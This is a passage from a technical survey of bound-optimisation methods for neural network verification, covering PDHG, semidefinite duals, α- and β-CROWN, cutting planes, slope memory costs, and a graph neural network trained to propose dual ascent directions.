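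Deeper networks need more copies of the variables, because the penalty on the disagreement at layer k + 1 contains W_{k+1}y_k, which ties together all the activations that feed the same unit. An ADMM solver can separate them by giving the linear layer its own copy of y_k. One step then handles each triangle separately, and another solves a least-squares problem for the linear layer. The matrix in that problem never changes, so the solver can factorise it once and reuse the result. Frank–Wolfe uses only forward and backward passes, so it needs no factorisation.

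The extra accuracy is useful only when the relaxation's optimum is high enough to prove the property and a rougher method stops just short.

### Working on the original variables

The nonconvex solver of Bunel, Hinder and colleagues adjusts the input and the units' outputs instead of the multipliers. All its variables lie between 0 and 1, so the researchers start each at 0.5, which avoids the poor initial values that can slow ascent on the older dual.

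In their experiments on CIFAR-10, this solver was 3 to 50 times as fast as supergradient ascent on that dual, depending on the network, and its bounds were always tighter. Momentum and a search for the best step length contributed to these results. They did not compare the solver with supergradient or proximal steps on the decomposition, so these speedups are not evidence that it would beat the methods in the OVAL table.

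### Primal-dual solvers on graphics processors

General-purpose linear programming has also moved towards methods that suit GPUs. The best known is PDLP, a solver based on the primal-dual hybrid gradient method (PDHG). *Reinforcement Learning to Accelerate Primal-Dual Hybrid Gradient for Linear Programming* (2026) explains that PDHG's updates need only matrix–vector products and projections, although the basic method can take many iterations to reach high accuracy.

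PDHG moves the internal values and the multipliers together. For the Lagrangian F(z) + ρ·h(z), one iteration is

z′ = P(z − τ∇_z[F(z) + ρ·h(z)]),
ρ′ = ρ + σh(2z′ − z).

P clips every variable to its allowed range, and τ and σ are the step sizes. Multipliers for inequalities must keep the correct sign. Supergradient ascent finds the best z for the current ρ, which is usually at a corner of the allowed region. PDHG instead takes one short step towards it, from z to z′, and then uses the extrapolated point 2z′ − z to update the multipliers.

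PDLP sets τ and σ through an overall step size and a primal weight, which balances progress between the primal and dual variables. *Parameter Tuning with Generalization Guarantees for GPU-Accelerated Linear Programming* (2026) describes both parameters and notes that the GPU version, cuPDLP, uses a different restart rule because the original is poorly suited to GPUs. PDLP therefore doesn't require a supergradient schedule, but it introduces other settings.

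To use PDLP for verification, one can dualise the linear layers and the triangle inequalities, leaving each variable's range as the only constraint. Any multipliers with the correct signs then give a valid bound, since a linear function over a box has a closed-form minimum. The verifier can often tighten this bound by discarding the multipliers for the triangle inequalities and evaluating q at the linear-layer multipliers. This puts the triangle inequalities back into the inner minimisation, so the bound cannot fall. The same step improved the bounds from DSG+.

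PDLP's reputation has improved as its GPU versions have developed. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* presents them as potential rivals to simplex and interior-point solvers, despite the traditional view that first-order methods cannot give accurate solutions. Verification should tolerate inaccuracy relatively well, because a branch-and-bound verifier only needs each bound to reach zero. But there is little direct evidence of how PDLP performs in verification, and the unsuccessful PDHG trial by Bunel, Hinder and colleagues predates the restarted versions. Interest in the combination continues, and *Learning to Optimize by Differentiable Programming* (2026) includes verification as a case study in first-order primal-dual optimisation.

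The closest recent test comes from outside neural network verification. *GEAR* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends bound propagation to general nonlinear programs with many constraints. Its solver divides the input region into boxes. On each box, it replaces the objective and constraints with linear bounds, adds the constraints to the objective, each weighted by a multiplier, and evaluates the dual function in closed form. For example, when minimising x on [0, 1] subject to x ≥ 1/2, ignoring the constraint gives a bound of 0, while a multiplier of 1 gives the exact minimum, 1/2.

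The solver first improves these multipliers with a fixed number of Adam steps. Zhou and colleagues found that Adam can stop far from the optimum of the linear program, so they also run PDHG on a batch of boxes and keep whichever multipliers give the best bound. This is a sensible way to add PDHG to an existing verifier, because a poor result from PDHG cannot make the stored bound worse.

Their complete solver settled 421 of 505 test problems within 180 seconds each, compared with 401 for Gurobi. In an ablation, adding constraint-aware bounds and a method for shrinking the boxes raised the number settled from 269 to 366. This step combined Adam, PDHG and the shrinking method, so the gain is only weak evidence of PDHG's own effect. The solver settled no problem with more than 1,000 variables, and the linear program for a convolutional network usually has many thousands.

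### Tuning ascent on semidefinite duals

Dathathri and colleagues kept the basic subgradient method for their semidefinite relaxation and improved its starting point, regularisation and learning rates. Their method descends instead of ascending because it bounds the largest violation of a property from above. Their dual has multipliers λ for the network's constraints and κ for the requirement that each rescaled activation lies between −1 and 1.

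They start with λ = 0 and use a formula for the best κ. If g is the gradient of a linear objective with respect to the activations, each activation's κ is |g_i|, and one further entry is the sum of these values. The resulting bound is the largest value the objective can take when each activation varies freely within its range. This is therefore comparable to starting the decomposition with zero multipliers, but the formula gives κ directly, without trial and error.

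The constraint on each activation is redundant because other constraints imply it, and there is always an optimal solution in which the activations' entries of κ are zero. Positive values still help early in the run. The bound depends on the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix, and κ is added to the diagonal of that matrix, which keeps negative eigenvalues from disrupting the first steps. Later, the researchers either penalise κ or fix these entries at zero, and both choices occasionally improved the final bound.

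Dathathri and colleagues found that the multipliers for linear and quadratic constraints worked best with different learning rates, and that they needed an adaptive method such as Adam or RMSProp to keep the optimisation stable. On some architectures, it also helped to adjust the rates separately for the quadratic ReLU constraints and for the extra entry of κ. They report no measurements of each trick alone, so their list is good for finding things to try but doesn't show how much each one helps.

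They also saved time by approximating the eigenvalue computation during optimisation. The approximate method, Lanczos, takes about 0.2 seconds per iteration on a large convolutional network, while an exact computation takes five minutes. The approximation is good enough for choosing a direction, but they used the exact method for the final certificate.

On small networks, the resulting bounds were only slightly worse than those from a commercial interior-point solver, so better optimisation could have improved them only a little. Tightening the intermediate bounds helped more. On three small MNIST networks, computing them with CROWN instead of interval arithmetic almost closed the gap between the proved robustness and the robustness observed under attack, though the gap grew again with network size. The method took up to about 15 minutes per problem on the small networks and three hours on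 the convolutional ones.

### Choosing a method

For a ReLU network on a GPU, supergradient ascent on the decomposition is a reasonable baseline. It takes little code, it processes the layers in parallel, and Adam with a decreasing step size works well on the published benchmarks. If the bound oscillates or a suitable schedule is hard to find, the proximal solver is worth trying next, since it reuses the same corner computation. The results on Wide and Deep give some reason to prefer the proximal solver on larger networks, but a sensible trial would compare the two methods on a few dozen properties at equal running time.

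An exact linear programming solver is most useful for small problems and for measuring how far the other methods are from the optimum. PDHG looks more promising when a verifier has added constraints that link many units, because the closed-form corner solutions then no longer apply. It can also run alongside ascent as a second source of multipliers. ADMM is worth the extra copies and factorisations only when the relaxation's optimum is just high enough to prove the property.

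If the exact optimum of the triangle relaxation is well below zero, none of these solvers will help, and the verifier should split the problem or use a tighter relaxation. A semidefinite dual is practical when there are only a few properties and each can have minutes or hours of GPU time. In branch and bound, a verifier may need thousands of bounds per property, so the more serious alternative to these solvers is α-CROWN, which optimises the slopes used in bound propagation.

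## Optimising the slopes of linear bounds instead

α-CROWN also runs gradient ascent, but it leaves most of the work of setting the multipliers to bound propagation. One backward pass computes every multiplier, and the only free choices in that pass are the slopes α of the lower lines αz ≤ ReLU(z), each between 0 and 1. CROWN sets these slopes by a fixed rule. *Fast and Complete*, the paper that introduced α-CROWN, treats them as variables and adjusts them to raise the final bound.

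In the toy network, the backward pass gives ρ = (−α, 0.5), where α is the slope for the first unit. The pass uses the upper line for the second unit, and that line has no free slope. Substituting these multipliers into the dual function gives

q = −0.5 − |α − 0.5|.

CROWN's choice of α = 1 gives a bound of −1. Setting α to 0.5 raises the bound to −0.5, the optimum of the triangle relaxation, so this optimum can be found by searching over one variable instead of two.

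### Ascent through the backward pass

An iteration of α-CROWN has four steps:

1. Run the backward pass with the current slopes, which gives a linear lower bound on the output in terms of the input.
2. Minimise that linear function over C to get the bound.
3. Differentiate the bound with respect to every slope, using the automatic differentiation of a deep learning library.
4. Move the slopes along the gradient and clip them to the range from 0 to 1.

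These multipliers are a sensible place to search because the backward pass gives each ambiguous unit a multiplier that maximises the unit's own term in the dual bound. By the corner formula, this term is min(ρl, 0, (ρ − c)u). If c is negative, the term reaches its maximum, zero, whenever ρ lies between c and 0. These are exactly the values αc, so the slope α determines which of these equally good multipliers is used. If c is positive, the term is highest at ρ = cu/(u − l), where the corners at l and u give the same value.

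Optimising the slopes removes much of the zigzagging described earlier. In the toy run with a constant step of 0.5, ρ₂ jumped between 0 and 1, on either side of an edge at 0.5. The backward pass keeps ρ₂ exactly on that edge. Optimising the slopes also removes the delay of one layer per step, because the derivative runs through the whole backward pass and each slope's update accounts for all the layers at once.

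Step sizes also become easier to choose, because the best slopes, unlike the best multipliers, do not change with the scale of the network's output. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses 20 Adam iterations with a step size that starts at 0.1 and shrinks by 2% each iteration. A slope that always moves in the same direction can travel about 1.7 in those 20 iterations, more than its whole range. The branch-and-bound settings of De Palma and colleagues let a multiplier travel only about 0.09.

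Some kinks remain. The toy objective still has a corner at α = 0.5, and steps of fixed length can jump back and forth across it. Every setting of the slopes gives a valid bound, so the verifier can again store the best bound it finds.

With two or more hidden layers, slopes from different layers multiply each other, and the bound is no longer a concave function of the slopes. If slopes of 0 in later layers make c zero for an earlier unit, that unit's slope has no effect on the bound and its gradient is zero. Ascent on α can therefore stop at a point that is not the maximum. Ascent on the multipliers does not have this problem, because the dual function q is concave.

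*Fast and Complete* compared α-CROWN with the proximal solver on the decomposition, using the same splitting rule and a one-hour limit:

| Properties | Mean time, proximal | Mean time, α-CROWN | Mean subproblems, proximal | Mean subproblems, α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (hard) | 628 s | 634 s | 91,880 | 96,755 |
| Wide | 511 s | 375 s | 45,855 | 53,481 |
| Deep | 230 s | 82 s | 6,721 | 1,439 |

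α-CROWN gained nothing on the hard Base properties. On Wide it saved time despite bounding more subproblems, so its advantage there was speed. On Deep it needed far fewer subproblems, which suggests tighter bounds. The two verifiers had separate implementations, and α-CROWN could also improve its intermediate bounds, so the table does not isolate the effect of searching over slopes.

### Matching the triangle bound and exceeding it

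With the intermediate bounds held fixed, the best slopes give the optimum of the triangle relaxation. *Fast and Complete* derives this from Salman and colleagues' result that the slopes correspond to dual variables of the linear program. Solving the linear program exactly therefore can't give a tighter bound than α-CROWN with the best slopes, though α-CROWN may stop before finding them.

α-CROWN can exceed that optimum by changing the intermediate bounds too. These bounds come from backward passes of their own, which have their own slopes, so the gradient of the final bound can reach those slopes as well. A linear programming solver has to hold l and u fixed, because the problem stops being linear once they become variables.

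A small extension of the toy network shows the effect. It feeds the original output, z₃ = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), into another ReLU and outputs −ReLU(z₃). Both z₃ and the new output are always 0.

| Slopes | Range found for z₃ | Bound on the output |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN's slopes everywhere | [−1, 1] | −1 |
| Optimised for the output only | [−1, 1] | −0.75 |
| Optimised for z₃ as well | [−0.5, 0.5] | −0.5 |

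An exact solver given the range [−1, 1] would also return −0.75. α-CROWN reaches a better bound of −0.5 because it tightens the range, which makes the triangle smaller. A solver given the range [−0.5, 0.5] would return the same bound. *Fast and Complete* plots the same pattern on a larger problem. Optimising the slopes soon gave a tighter bound than the initial linear program, but a new linear program built on the improved intermediate bounds was slightly tighter.

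The barrier of Salman and colleagues still applies. No choice of slopes can make the range of z₃ narrower than [−0.5, 0.5], because that is the tightest range the triangle relaxation of the first layer allows.

The equality with the triangle optimum also needs a condition that Wang and colleagues do not state in Corollary 3.2.1, their version of the result. The intermediate bounds must not be tighter than the range that the relaxation of the earlier layers allows. Suppose a stronger method proves that z₃ lies in [−0.1, 0.1]. The triangle over this range excludes values of z₃ above 0.1, so the linear program's optimum is −0.1. The backward pass uses the range only to draw the upper line and still allows z₃ to reach 0.5, so the best slopes give −0.3. Ascent on the full set of multipliers can still reach −0.1 by setting the third unit's multiplier to 0.

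Bounds from bound propagation satisfy the condition automatically, but those from an exact solver may not. Wang and colleagues used one such solver, a mixed-integer solver, to tighten the intermediate bounds of some small networks. An extra multiplier for the constraint z₃ ≤ 0.1 would eliminate the loss.

### The cost of joint optimisation

Optimising every intermediate bound separately requires on the order of L²d² slopes in a network with L layers of d units, because each of the roughly Ld units needs its own slopes for all the layers before it. Wang and colleagues let all the units in a layer share one set of slopes, which reduces the total to around L²d. *Fast and Complete* used a single set of roughly Ld slopes for all the bounds, which left less freedom to tighten them.

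Optimising only the final bound can also loosen an intermediate bound, which can make more units ambiguous. In *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, LeCates and Wu (2026) prevent this by always using the tightest intermediate bound found so far. They compute the gradient as if the current bound were in use, because otherwise the slopes that produced a looser bound would receive no gradient and could not improve. They also keep separate slopes for lower and upper output bounds, since the best values for the two usually differ.

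Such details change the results. On 11 benchmarks from the 2025 verification competition, LeCates and Wu compared Luna on a CPU with auto_LiRPA, the most widely used implementation of α-CROWN. Both tools ran 20 iterations with a step size of 0.5. Luna's average output ranges were narrower on five benchmarks, equal on four and slightly wider on two. On one benchmark, the average width was 43.4 with Luna and 48.5 with auto_LiRPA. Papers that use α-CROWN as a baseline should therefore specify the implementation.

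Verifiers often skip joint optimisation in branch and bound. Wang and colleagues found it too slow to recompute all the intermediate bounds for every subproblem, so they computed them once, before any splits, and afterwards updated only the bounds of the split units. This makes the relaxation looser but lets the verifier explore many more subproblems, which they found worthwhile on most networks. Once the intermediate bounds are fixed, the best bound that optimising the slopes can give is again the optimum of the triangle relaxation.

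### Multipliers for the splits

α-CROWN makes only partial use of a split. If the verifier assumes that a pre-activation z is non-negative, the backward pass can replace that unit's triangle with the line y = z. But it still minimises the final linear function over the whole of C, including inputs for which z is negative.

In the toy network, suppose the verifier splits on z₁ ≥ 0 and keeps the old range for the second unit. The lower bound is then x − (x + 1)/2, which falls to −1 at x = −1, an input that the split excludes. Wang and colleagues add the missing constraint with a multiplier β ≥ 0. Their method, β-CROWN, subtracts βz₁ from the lower bound, which is valid because βz₁ is non-negative wherever the split holds. The bound becomes

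−0.5 − |β − 0.5|,

and its maximum, −0.5, is the optimum of the linear program with the split constraint. For a split on z < 0, the method adds βz instead.

β-CROWN changes the backward pass very little. It adds one term at each split unit, so an iteration takes about as long as before. With the slopes and intermediate bounds fixed, the bound is concave in β, and projected supergradient ascent can maximise it. Corollary 3.2.1 says that the best α and β together give the optimum of the triangle relaxation with all its split constraints, subject to the condition above on the intermediate bounds.

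The multipliers also let the verifier discard cases in which splits contradict each other. Suppose it assumes that the first toy unit is active and the second inactive. No input satisfies both assumptions, but without β the lower bound is x, whose minimum is −1, and there are no slopes left to adjust or units left to split. With β = 1 for the first unit, the bound rises to 0 and the verifier can discard the case. *Fast and Complete* proves that branch and bound with α-CROWN alone is incomplete for this reason. Its verifier calls a linear programming solver once more than 12,000 subproblems remain open, whereas β-CROWN needs no such solver.

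Ascent on the decomposition does not have this problem, because its inner minimisation restricts z_B to the side chosen by the split. β-CROWN restores the same freedom by changing the multiplier of a unit split to its active side from c, where α-CROWN would fix it, to ρ = c + β.

Unlike α, β has no upper limit, and its best value grows with the scale of the network's output. Wang and colleagues start its step size at 0.05, so in 20 iterations β can rise from 0 to only about 0.83. In the contradictory case above, a single run would end with a bound of about −0.17. The step size for β is therefore more likely than α's to need tuning on a new network.

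### When the relaxation is the limit

Better slopes cannot prove the property if the best attainable triangle bound is negative, and the exact solutions of Salman and colleagues suggest that this is common. The alternatives to splitting are relaxations that capture more of the relationships between values.

Anderson and colleagues published a tighter relaxation in 2020 that bounds each ReLU's output using all the inputs of its linear layer. Take y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), with x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1. The pre-activation ranges from −1 to 1, so the triangle relaxation allows y up to (x₁ + x₂)/2. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 it allows 0.5, although the true output is 0. The tighter relaxation adds y ≤ x₁ and y ≤ x₂, and the second constraint rules out 0.5 at this point. The number of such constraints can grow exponentially with the number of inputs to a unit.

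De Palma and colleagues made this relaxation usable in *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Active Sets* (2021). Their solver runs supergradient ascent on the multipliers of a small active set of constraints, and from time to time adds the constraint that the current inner solution violates most. They also developed a Frank–Wolfe solver for the same relaxation, whose sparse updates keep memory use proportional to the size of the network.

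In published results for the OVAL benchmark collected by Wang and colleagues, the active-set solver, which uses the tighter relaxation, reduced the mean number of subproblems by a factor of 16 on Base, 33 on Wide and 5 on Deep compared with the proximal solver on the triangle relaxation. Mean time fell by only 53%, 67% and 29%, because each bound took longer to compute. β-CROWN was faster still with the same splitting rule, even though it uses only the triangle relaxation. Wang and colleagues add that the active-set solver is hard to implement efficiently because it needs a customised convolution routine.

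This relaxation would not help the toy network. Each unit has a single input, so the triangle is already the tightest relaxation of each unit on its own. The verifier needs a constraint that links the two units, such as y₁ ≥ y₂. Such constraints, which hold for the real network but not everywhere in the relaxation, are called cutting planes. Adding κ(y₂ − y₁) to the output, with κ = 1, cancels the output and proves the bound 0 without a split.

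GCP-CROWN extends bound propagation to general cutting planes by giving each one a non-negative multiplier like κ. The verifier still has to find useful cuts, which GCP-CROWN takes from a mixed-integer programming solver and a later method, BICCOS, infers from the branch-and-bound tree. Adding cuts raises the highest bound the ascent can reach, but it also makes the optimisation harder because there are more multipliers.

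SDP-CROWN, published in 2025, addresses a weakness that appears when the input region is a ball instead of a box. Suppose the pre-activations of 100 units lie in a ball of radius r. The sum of their ReLU outputs is at most 10r, but the triangle relaxation allows 55r because it bounds each unit with an upper line drawn for that unit's full range. SDP-CROWN uses the theory of semidefinite relaxations to derive a linear bound that accounts for the ball, and adds only one parameter per layer. In theory, the new bound can be tighter by a factor of up to √n for a layer of n units. This makes it attractive for perturbations limited by Euclidean distance. The usual limit on each pixel separately defines a box, which does not couple the inputs in this way.

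For box-shaped regions, fast bounds with many splits have often beaten tighter relaxations. Wang and colleagues tested β-CROWN on seven networks from the semidefinite experiments of Dathathri and colleagues, and it proved more images robust than the semidefinite method on every network. On one adversarially trained MNIST network, β-CROWN proved 70.5% of images robust, compared with 43.4% for the semidefinite method. Attacks showed that at most 76.5% could be robust. β-CROWN took an average of 21 seconds per image, compared with more than 20 hours for the semidefinite method. On one of the CIFAR-10 networks, β-CROWN proved only 46.5% of images robust against an upper limit of 65%, so splitting does not close every gap within a practical time.

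### Current practice

The two best tools in recent competitions, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, use optimised slopes. They came first and second in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Both rely on auto_LiRPA for their bounds, as LeCates and Wu point out. PyRAT and CORA, which came third and fourth, mainly propagate zonotopes instead, a family of symmetric convex sets.

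These rankings are only indirect evidence that optimising slopes helps. Kaulen and colleagues list many other components of α,β-CROWN, including cutting planes from GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, and a mixed-integer solver for smaller networks. The 2025 rules also gave no bonus for proving a property sooner within the time limit.

The main addition in 2025 was Clip-and-Verify, which uses constraints to discard parts of a subproblem's region and tighten its intermediate bounds. Its developers report that it cut both problem size and running time by more than half when verifying neural Lyapunov functions, which certify that a control system is stable. Zhou and colleagues use similar clipping in GEAR and explain that better multipliers cannot recover information lost when the linear bounds were constructed.

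### The memory that slopes require

Fast bounds are most useful when computed in large batches. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes α,β-CROWN as able to process tens of thousands of subproblems at once on a GPU, and each subproblem needs its own slopes.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, found that the slopes take up most of the memory used in branch and bound. On an MNIST network with about 1.5 MB of weights, they attributed about 1.5 GB to the arrays that hold α. Peak memory grew almost in proportion to the batch size, from 212 MB at 512 to 1,537 MB at 4,096. Splitting the weights between two GPUs therefore did not reduce peak memory, which rose to 1,541 MB on each GPU because of the communication between them.

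Memory can be a problem even before any branching. On a CIFAR-100 network with about 95 MB of weights, α-CROWN proved the property without branching, but Vorobyov and Ilyushin estimated that its slopes took more than 4 GB. Plain CROWN, by contrast, doesn't need to store slopes for optimisation, and splitting the weights reduced its peak memory by 34% to 39% when they ran it on very wide networks.

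The 1.5 GB probably includes more than the slopes for the output bound. The MNIST network has at most about 1,500 hidden units, so one slope for each takes about 6 kB in single precision, but peak memory grew by about 370 kB for each additional subproblem in the batch. The rest must come from slopes for intermediate bounds or from working memory, such as gradients and Adam's running averages. Fixing the intermediate bounds would save the memory used for their slopes, but not all of the working memory.

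Vorobyov and Ilyushin propose dividing the slopes among several GPUs as the next step. On a single GPU, the simplest remedy is a smaller batch, which gives up some of the parallelism that makes α-CROWN fast. Supergradient ascent on the decomposition also stores a multiplier for each hidden unit in each subproblem, but it computes its supergradient from a formula, so it doesn't need to record the backward pass for automatic differentiation.

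## Training a network to propose the ascent direction

α-CROWN avoids much of the zigzagging by searching over slopes. Jaeckle and colleagues kept the multipliers and the decomposition and changed the direction of each step instead. Supergradient ascent adds a multiple of z_B − z_A to the multipliers, and their method adds a multiple of a vector that a trained graph neural network (GNN) computes. A GNN attaches a list of numbers to every node of a graph and updates each list using those of the neighbouring nodes. Here the graph is the network being verified.

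The 2021 paper trains a second GNN to choose which ReLU to split. Jaeckle describes the bounding method again in his thesis, and Jaeckle and Kumar published it separately in *Neural Lower Bounds for Verification* (2023).

### What bounding problems have in common

An ascent direction is worth learning because a verifier solves many similar problems. Two subproblems of one property differ only in their splits and some intermediate bounds. Two robustness properties of one network have different input regions and final layers but the same weights everywhere else. Even for two different networks, the variables, constraints and objective of the dual problem have the same form. Jaeckle and colleagues add that the weights are not random, because training fitted them to real data. They argue that this creates patterns that a trained model can detect but that are too complex for a person to see. Adam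 does not use these similarities or patterns, and it carries nothing over from earlier problems.

The hand-designed methods already use some of the problem's structure. The decomposition uses the layer structure to solve the inner problem in closed form, bound propagation uses the weights to set the starting multipliers, and branch and bound passes multipliers from parent to child. But none of these methods uses solved problems to predict how the multipliers of a new problem should move. The argument for doing so makes it plausible that there is something to learn, but does not show how much, or whether patterns from one network hold for another that was trained differently.

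The choice of a GNN also builds on an observation by Bunel and colleagues that their dual algorithms use operations much like the forward and backward passes of a neural network. Jaeckle and colleagues treat those algorithms as passes with a fixed update rule, and replace the rule with one that has trainable parameters. A GNN applies the same small functions at every node, so it can run on a network of any size, whereas an ordinary neural network would need a fixed number of inputs and could serve only one architecture.

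### From four features to a direction

The GNN has one node for each multiplier, and so one for each hidden pre-activation. Two nodes in consecutive layers are connected if the verified network connects the corresponding units, and the weight of that connection is the weight of the edge. Each iteration begins by solving the inner minimisation at the current multipliers, exactly as in supergradient ascent. Every node then receives four features:

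f = (ρ, z_A, z_B, z_B − z_A).

The fourth feature is redundant, since a linear layer can compute it from the second and third, but including it gives the GNN the supergradient directly. Jaeckle says he deliberately kept the features simple and relied on message passing for the rest.

The list of features omits the intermediate bounds l and u. For an ambiguous unit, z_B equals l, 0 or u, so the features include at most one of the two bounds. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Graph Neural Networks* (Jaeckle and Kumar) describes a related GNN that searches for adversarial examples and receives both bounds as input. Adding them to the bounding GNN's features would take almost no extra computation, because the verifier has already computed them.

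A small two-layer network, or multilayer perceptron, turns the four features into an embedding, a list of 32 numbers:

e = M₁ ReLU(M₀f + m₀) + m₁.

The matrices M and vectors m are trainable, and all nodes share them. At this point each embedding contains information about one unit only.

The forward pass then goes through the hidden layers from first to last. Write e_k[j] for the embedding of unit j in layer k. Its new value is

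e′_k[j] = ReLU( F₁e_k[j] + F₂(W_k e′_{k−1} + b_k)[j] + F₃a′_{k−1}[j] ),

where a′_{k−1}[j] is the average embedding of the units in layer k − 1 that feed unit j. The backward pass returns from last to first:

e″_k[j] = ReLU( B₁e′_k[j] + B₂(W_{k+1}ᵀ(e″_{k+1} − b_{k+1}))[j] + B₃a″_{k+1}[j] ),

where a″_{k+1}[j] is the average over the units that unit j feeds. The six matrices F and B are trainable and have 32 rows and 32 columns. W and b are the weights and biases of the verified network, and they stay fixed.

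The first term in each formula retains the node's existing embedding. The second passes the neighbours' embeddings through the weights of the network being verified, one coordinate at a time, before F₂ or B₂ mixes the coordinates. The third takes an unweighted average of the neighbours' embeddings, so its magnitude doesn't grow with the number of connections. Jaeckle included this normalisation to help the GNN work on architectures it was not trained on.

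An output vector o, also trainable, reduces each final embedding to one number. Together these numbers form the direction d, and the multipliers move along it:

d_k[j] = o·e″_k[j],  ρ ← ρ + s_t d.

Here s_t is the step size at iteration t. The next iteration solves the inner minimisation again and computes new features.

Jaeckle's printed formulas need two corrections. The forward formula uses b_{k−1}, which has the wrong length, instead of b_k. Both formulas also use the neighbouring layer's embeddings from before the current pass, although the text says that each layer uses the ones just updated. Using the updated embeddings lets a single forward and backward pass carry information from any hidden layer to any other, which removes the one-layer-per-step limit of supergradient ascent. Information would move only one layer per pass if the old embeddings were used. In the OVAL networks, information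 can also travel between distant units of the same convolutional layer by passing through a fully connected layer.

The formulas don't define the messages at the two ends, because there are no multipliers before the first hidden layer or after the last. The natural reading is that these messages are absent. In that case, the passes never use W₁ or W_n, and the input region and the property affect the direction only through ρ, z_A and z_B.

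With a linear output layer, these formulas contain about 7,400 trainable parameters. The same parameters produce directions for 3,172 multipliers on the Base network, 6,244 on Wide and 6,756 on Deep. Each iteration takes more computation than one of supergradient ascent, because message passing multiplies each weight matrix between hidden layers by 32 vectors on the way forward and 32 on the way back, instead of one each way. The embeddings also take about 0.8 MB of memory per subproblem on Wide in single precision, and the backward pass needs the forward embeddings of every layer. Jaeckle notes that larger embeddings significantly reduce the number of subproblems that fit in a batch.

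The features and messages don't refer to the ReLU of the verified network, so Jaeckle suggests using the same method for sigmoid and tanh networks, with a suitable convex relaxation for the inner problem.

### The GNN can reproduce supergradient ascent

Jaeckle and colleagues prove that, with the right parameters, the GNN's direction is exactly the supergradient. They construct these parameters and show that embeddings of size 2 are enough.

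Let g = z_B − z_A be the fourth feature of some node. Choose the first layer so that it returns g and −g:

M₀ = [0 0 0 1; 0 0 0 −1],

where the semicolon separates the two rows. Set m₀ and m₁ to zero, and let M₁ be the identity matrix. After the ReLU, the embedding is

e = (max(g, 0), max(−g, 0)).

Now set F₁ and B₁ to the identity and F₂, F₃, B₂ and B₃ to zero. No messages pass between nodes, and the ReLUs in the two passes change nothing because both entries of e are already non-negative. Finally, set o = (1, −1). The output is

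max(g, 0) − max(−g, 0) = g,

so d = z_B − z_A, as claimed. With embeddings of size 32, the other 30 coordinates can be zero.

A ReLU discards negative numbers, so the construction needs two coordinates, one for the positive part of g and one for the negative part. Jaeckle and Kumar use the same split for their attack GNN, which can reproduce three standard gradient attacks.

The proposition covers only plain supergradient ascent with the same step sizes, so it does not show that the GNN can match the baseline in the experiments, which uses Adam. Adam's update depends on running averages of past supergradients, while the GNN computes every embedding from the current features. Two Adam runs that reach the same multipliers by different routes will usually take different next steps, but the GNN gives the same direction in both cases.

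The proposition also shows only that suitable parameters exist, and training may not find them. With the best possible parameters, the average dual value over the training problems would be at least as high as with plain ascent. But training a GNN is a non-convex problem, and the optimiser may stop at parameters that are worse than the simple ones above. Even parameters that do well on the training problems may do badly on others. The proposition does establish that the architecture can match plain ascent, which would not be true if, for example, the features left out z_A and the supergradient.

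### A better rule for the toy network, and its failure

The toy network shows what a GNN could gain by departing from the supergradient. It has only one hidden layer, so no messages pass between nodes and each multiplier's direction depends on its own four features. Consider the rule

d = z_B − z_A/2 − ρ.

The GNN can represent this rule with the same construction as in the proof, using the row (−1, −½, 1, 0) and its negative in M₀.

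At ρ = (0, 0), as in the earlier run, the copies are z_A = (1, 1) and z_B = (0, 1). A step along the supergradient, (−1, 0), lowers the bound. The rule instead gives d = (−0.5, 0.5), and a step of size 1 in that direction reaches the bound's maximum, −0.5. The copies at the maximum are the same as at the start, so the supergradient is still (−1, 0) and would move the multipliers away from the maximum. The rule gives (0, 0) there, because the term −ρ cancels the rest. The current multipliers are therefore a useful feature here, even though the supergradient update formula does not need them.

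Multiplying the network's output by ten changes the best multipliers to (−5, 5) and the maximum of the dual function to −5. The features at ρ = (0, 0) are the same as before, so the rule again moves to (−0.5, 0.5). There it returns the direction (0, 0) and stops, with a bound of −9.5. Ordinary supergradient ascent would continue, since the supergradient at that point is (−1, 0).

I chose this rule by hand for one network, so it says nothing about how well a trained GNN does.

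Training on networks with outputs of different sizes might produce a more general rule, but the features at ρ = (0, 0) are identical for the two toy networks, so no rule based on them can choose the right length for both first steps. Starting from the multipliers of bound propagation would help, because they grow with the output and so indicate its scale.

### A step size that grows

Both the 2021 paper and the thesis give the step size as

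s_t = s₀·√t,

with s₀ = 10⁻³. The text around the formula says that the step size decays, so that steps become smaller near the optimum, but √t increases with t. The likely intention is s₀/√t, a common schedule for supergradient methods. The two versions differ a lot over the 100 iterations that the method runs:

| Schedule | Step size at t = 1 | Step size at t = 100 | Total of all 100 step sizes |
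|---|---|---|---|
| s₀·√t | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| s₀/√t | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.019 |

If the GNN returned the same direction every time, the multipliers would travel 36 times as far under the printed schedule.

The step-size formula matters less for the GNN than it would for Adam, which moves each multiplier by at most about the step size. The GNN's output can have any magnitude, so training can partly compensate for steps that are too long or too short. It cannot compensate fully because the GNN's input features do not include the iteration number.

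Public code does not settle the question. The documentation of OVAL, the research group's own verifier, lists no learned bounding methods. According to the same documentation, the framework also does not include learned methods for branching or for finding counterexamples. The attack GNN of Jaeckle and Kumar uses a single step-size parameter, so it does not help either. Anyone reimplementing the method should compare the formula with the one in *Neural Lower Bounds for Verification* and use the same schedule for training and testing.

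### What the training rewards

Training needs no examples of good directions or optimal multipliers, because the dual function itself measures how well the GNN is doing. For each training subproblem, the GNN runs for K = 100 iterations from the starting multipliers, and the loss is

−Σ γᵗ q(ρ_t), summed over t = 1 to K, with γ = 0.99.

Minimising the loss therefore means raising the bounds along the whole run. The direction chosen at the first iteration affects all 100 terms, so a step that lowers the bound can still reduce the loss if it leads to better bounds later. A supergradient contains no information about later steps.

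The discount factor γ sets the balance between early and late progress. At 0.99, the last bound has a weight of 0.37, and the first 50 bounds have 62% of the total weight. Values of γ closer to 1 put relatively more emphasis on the final bound, as Jaeckle writes, but never give it more weight than an earlier one. Giving early bounds more weight suits a verifier that can stop as soon as a bound reaches zero.

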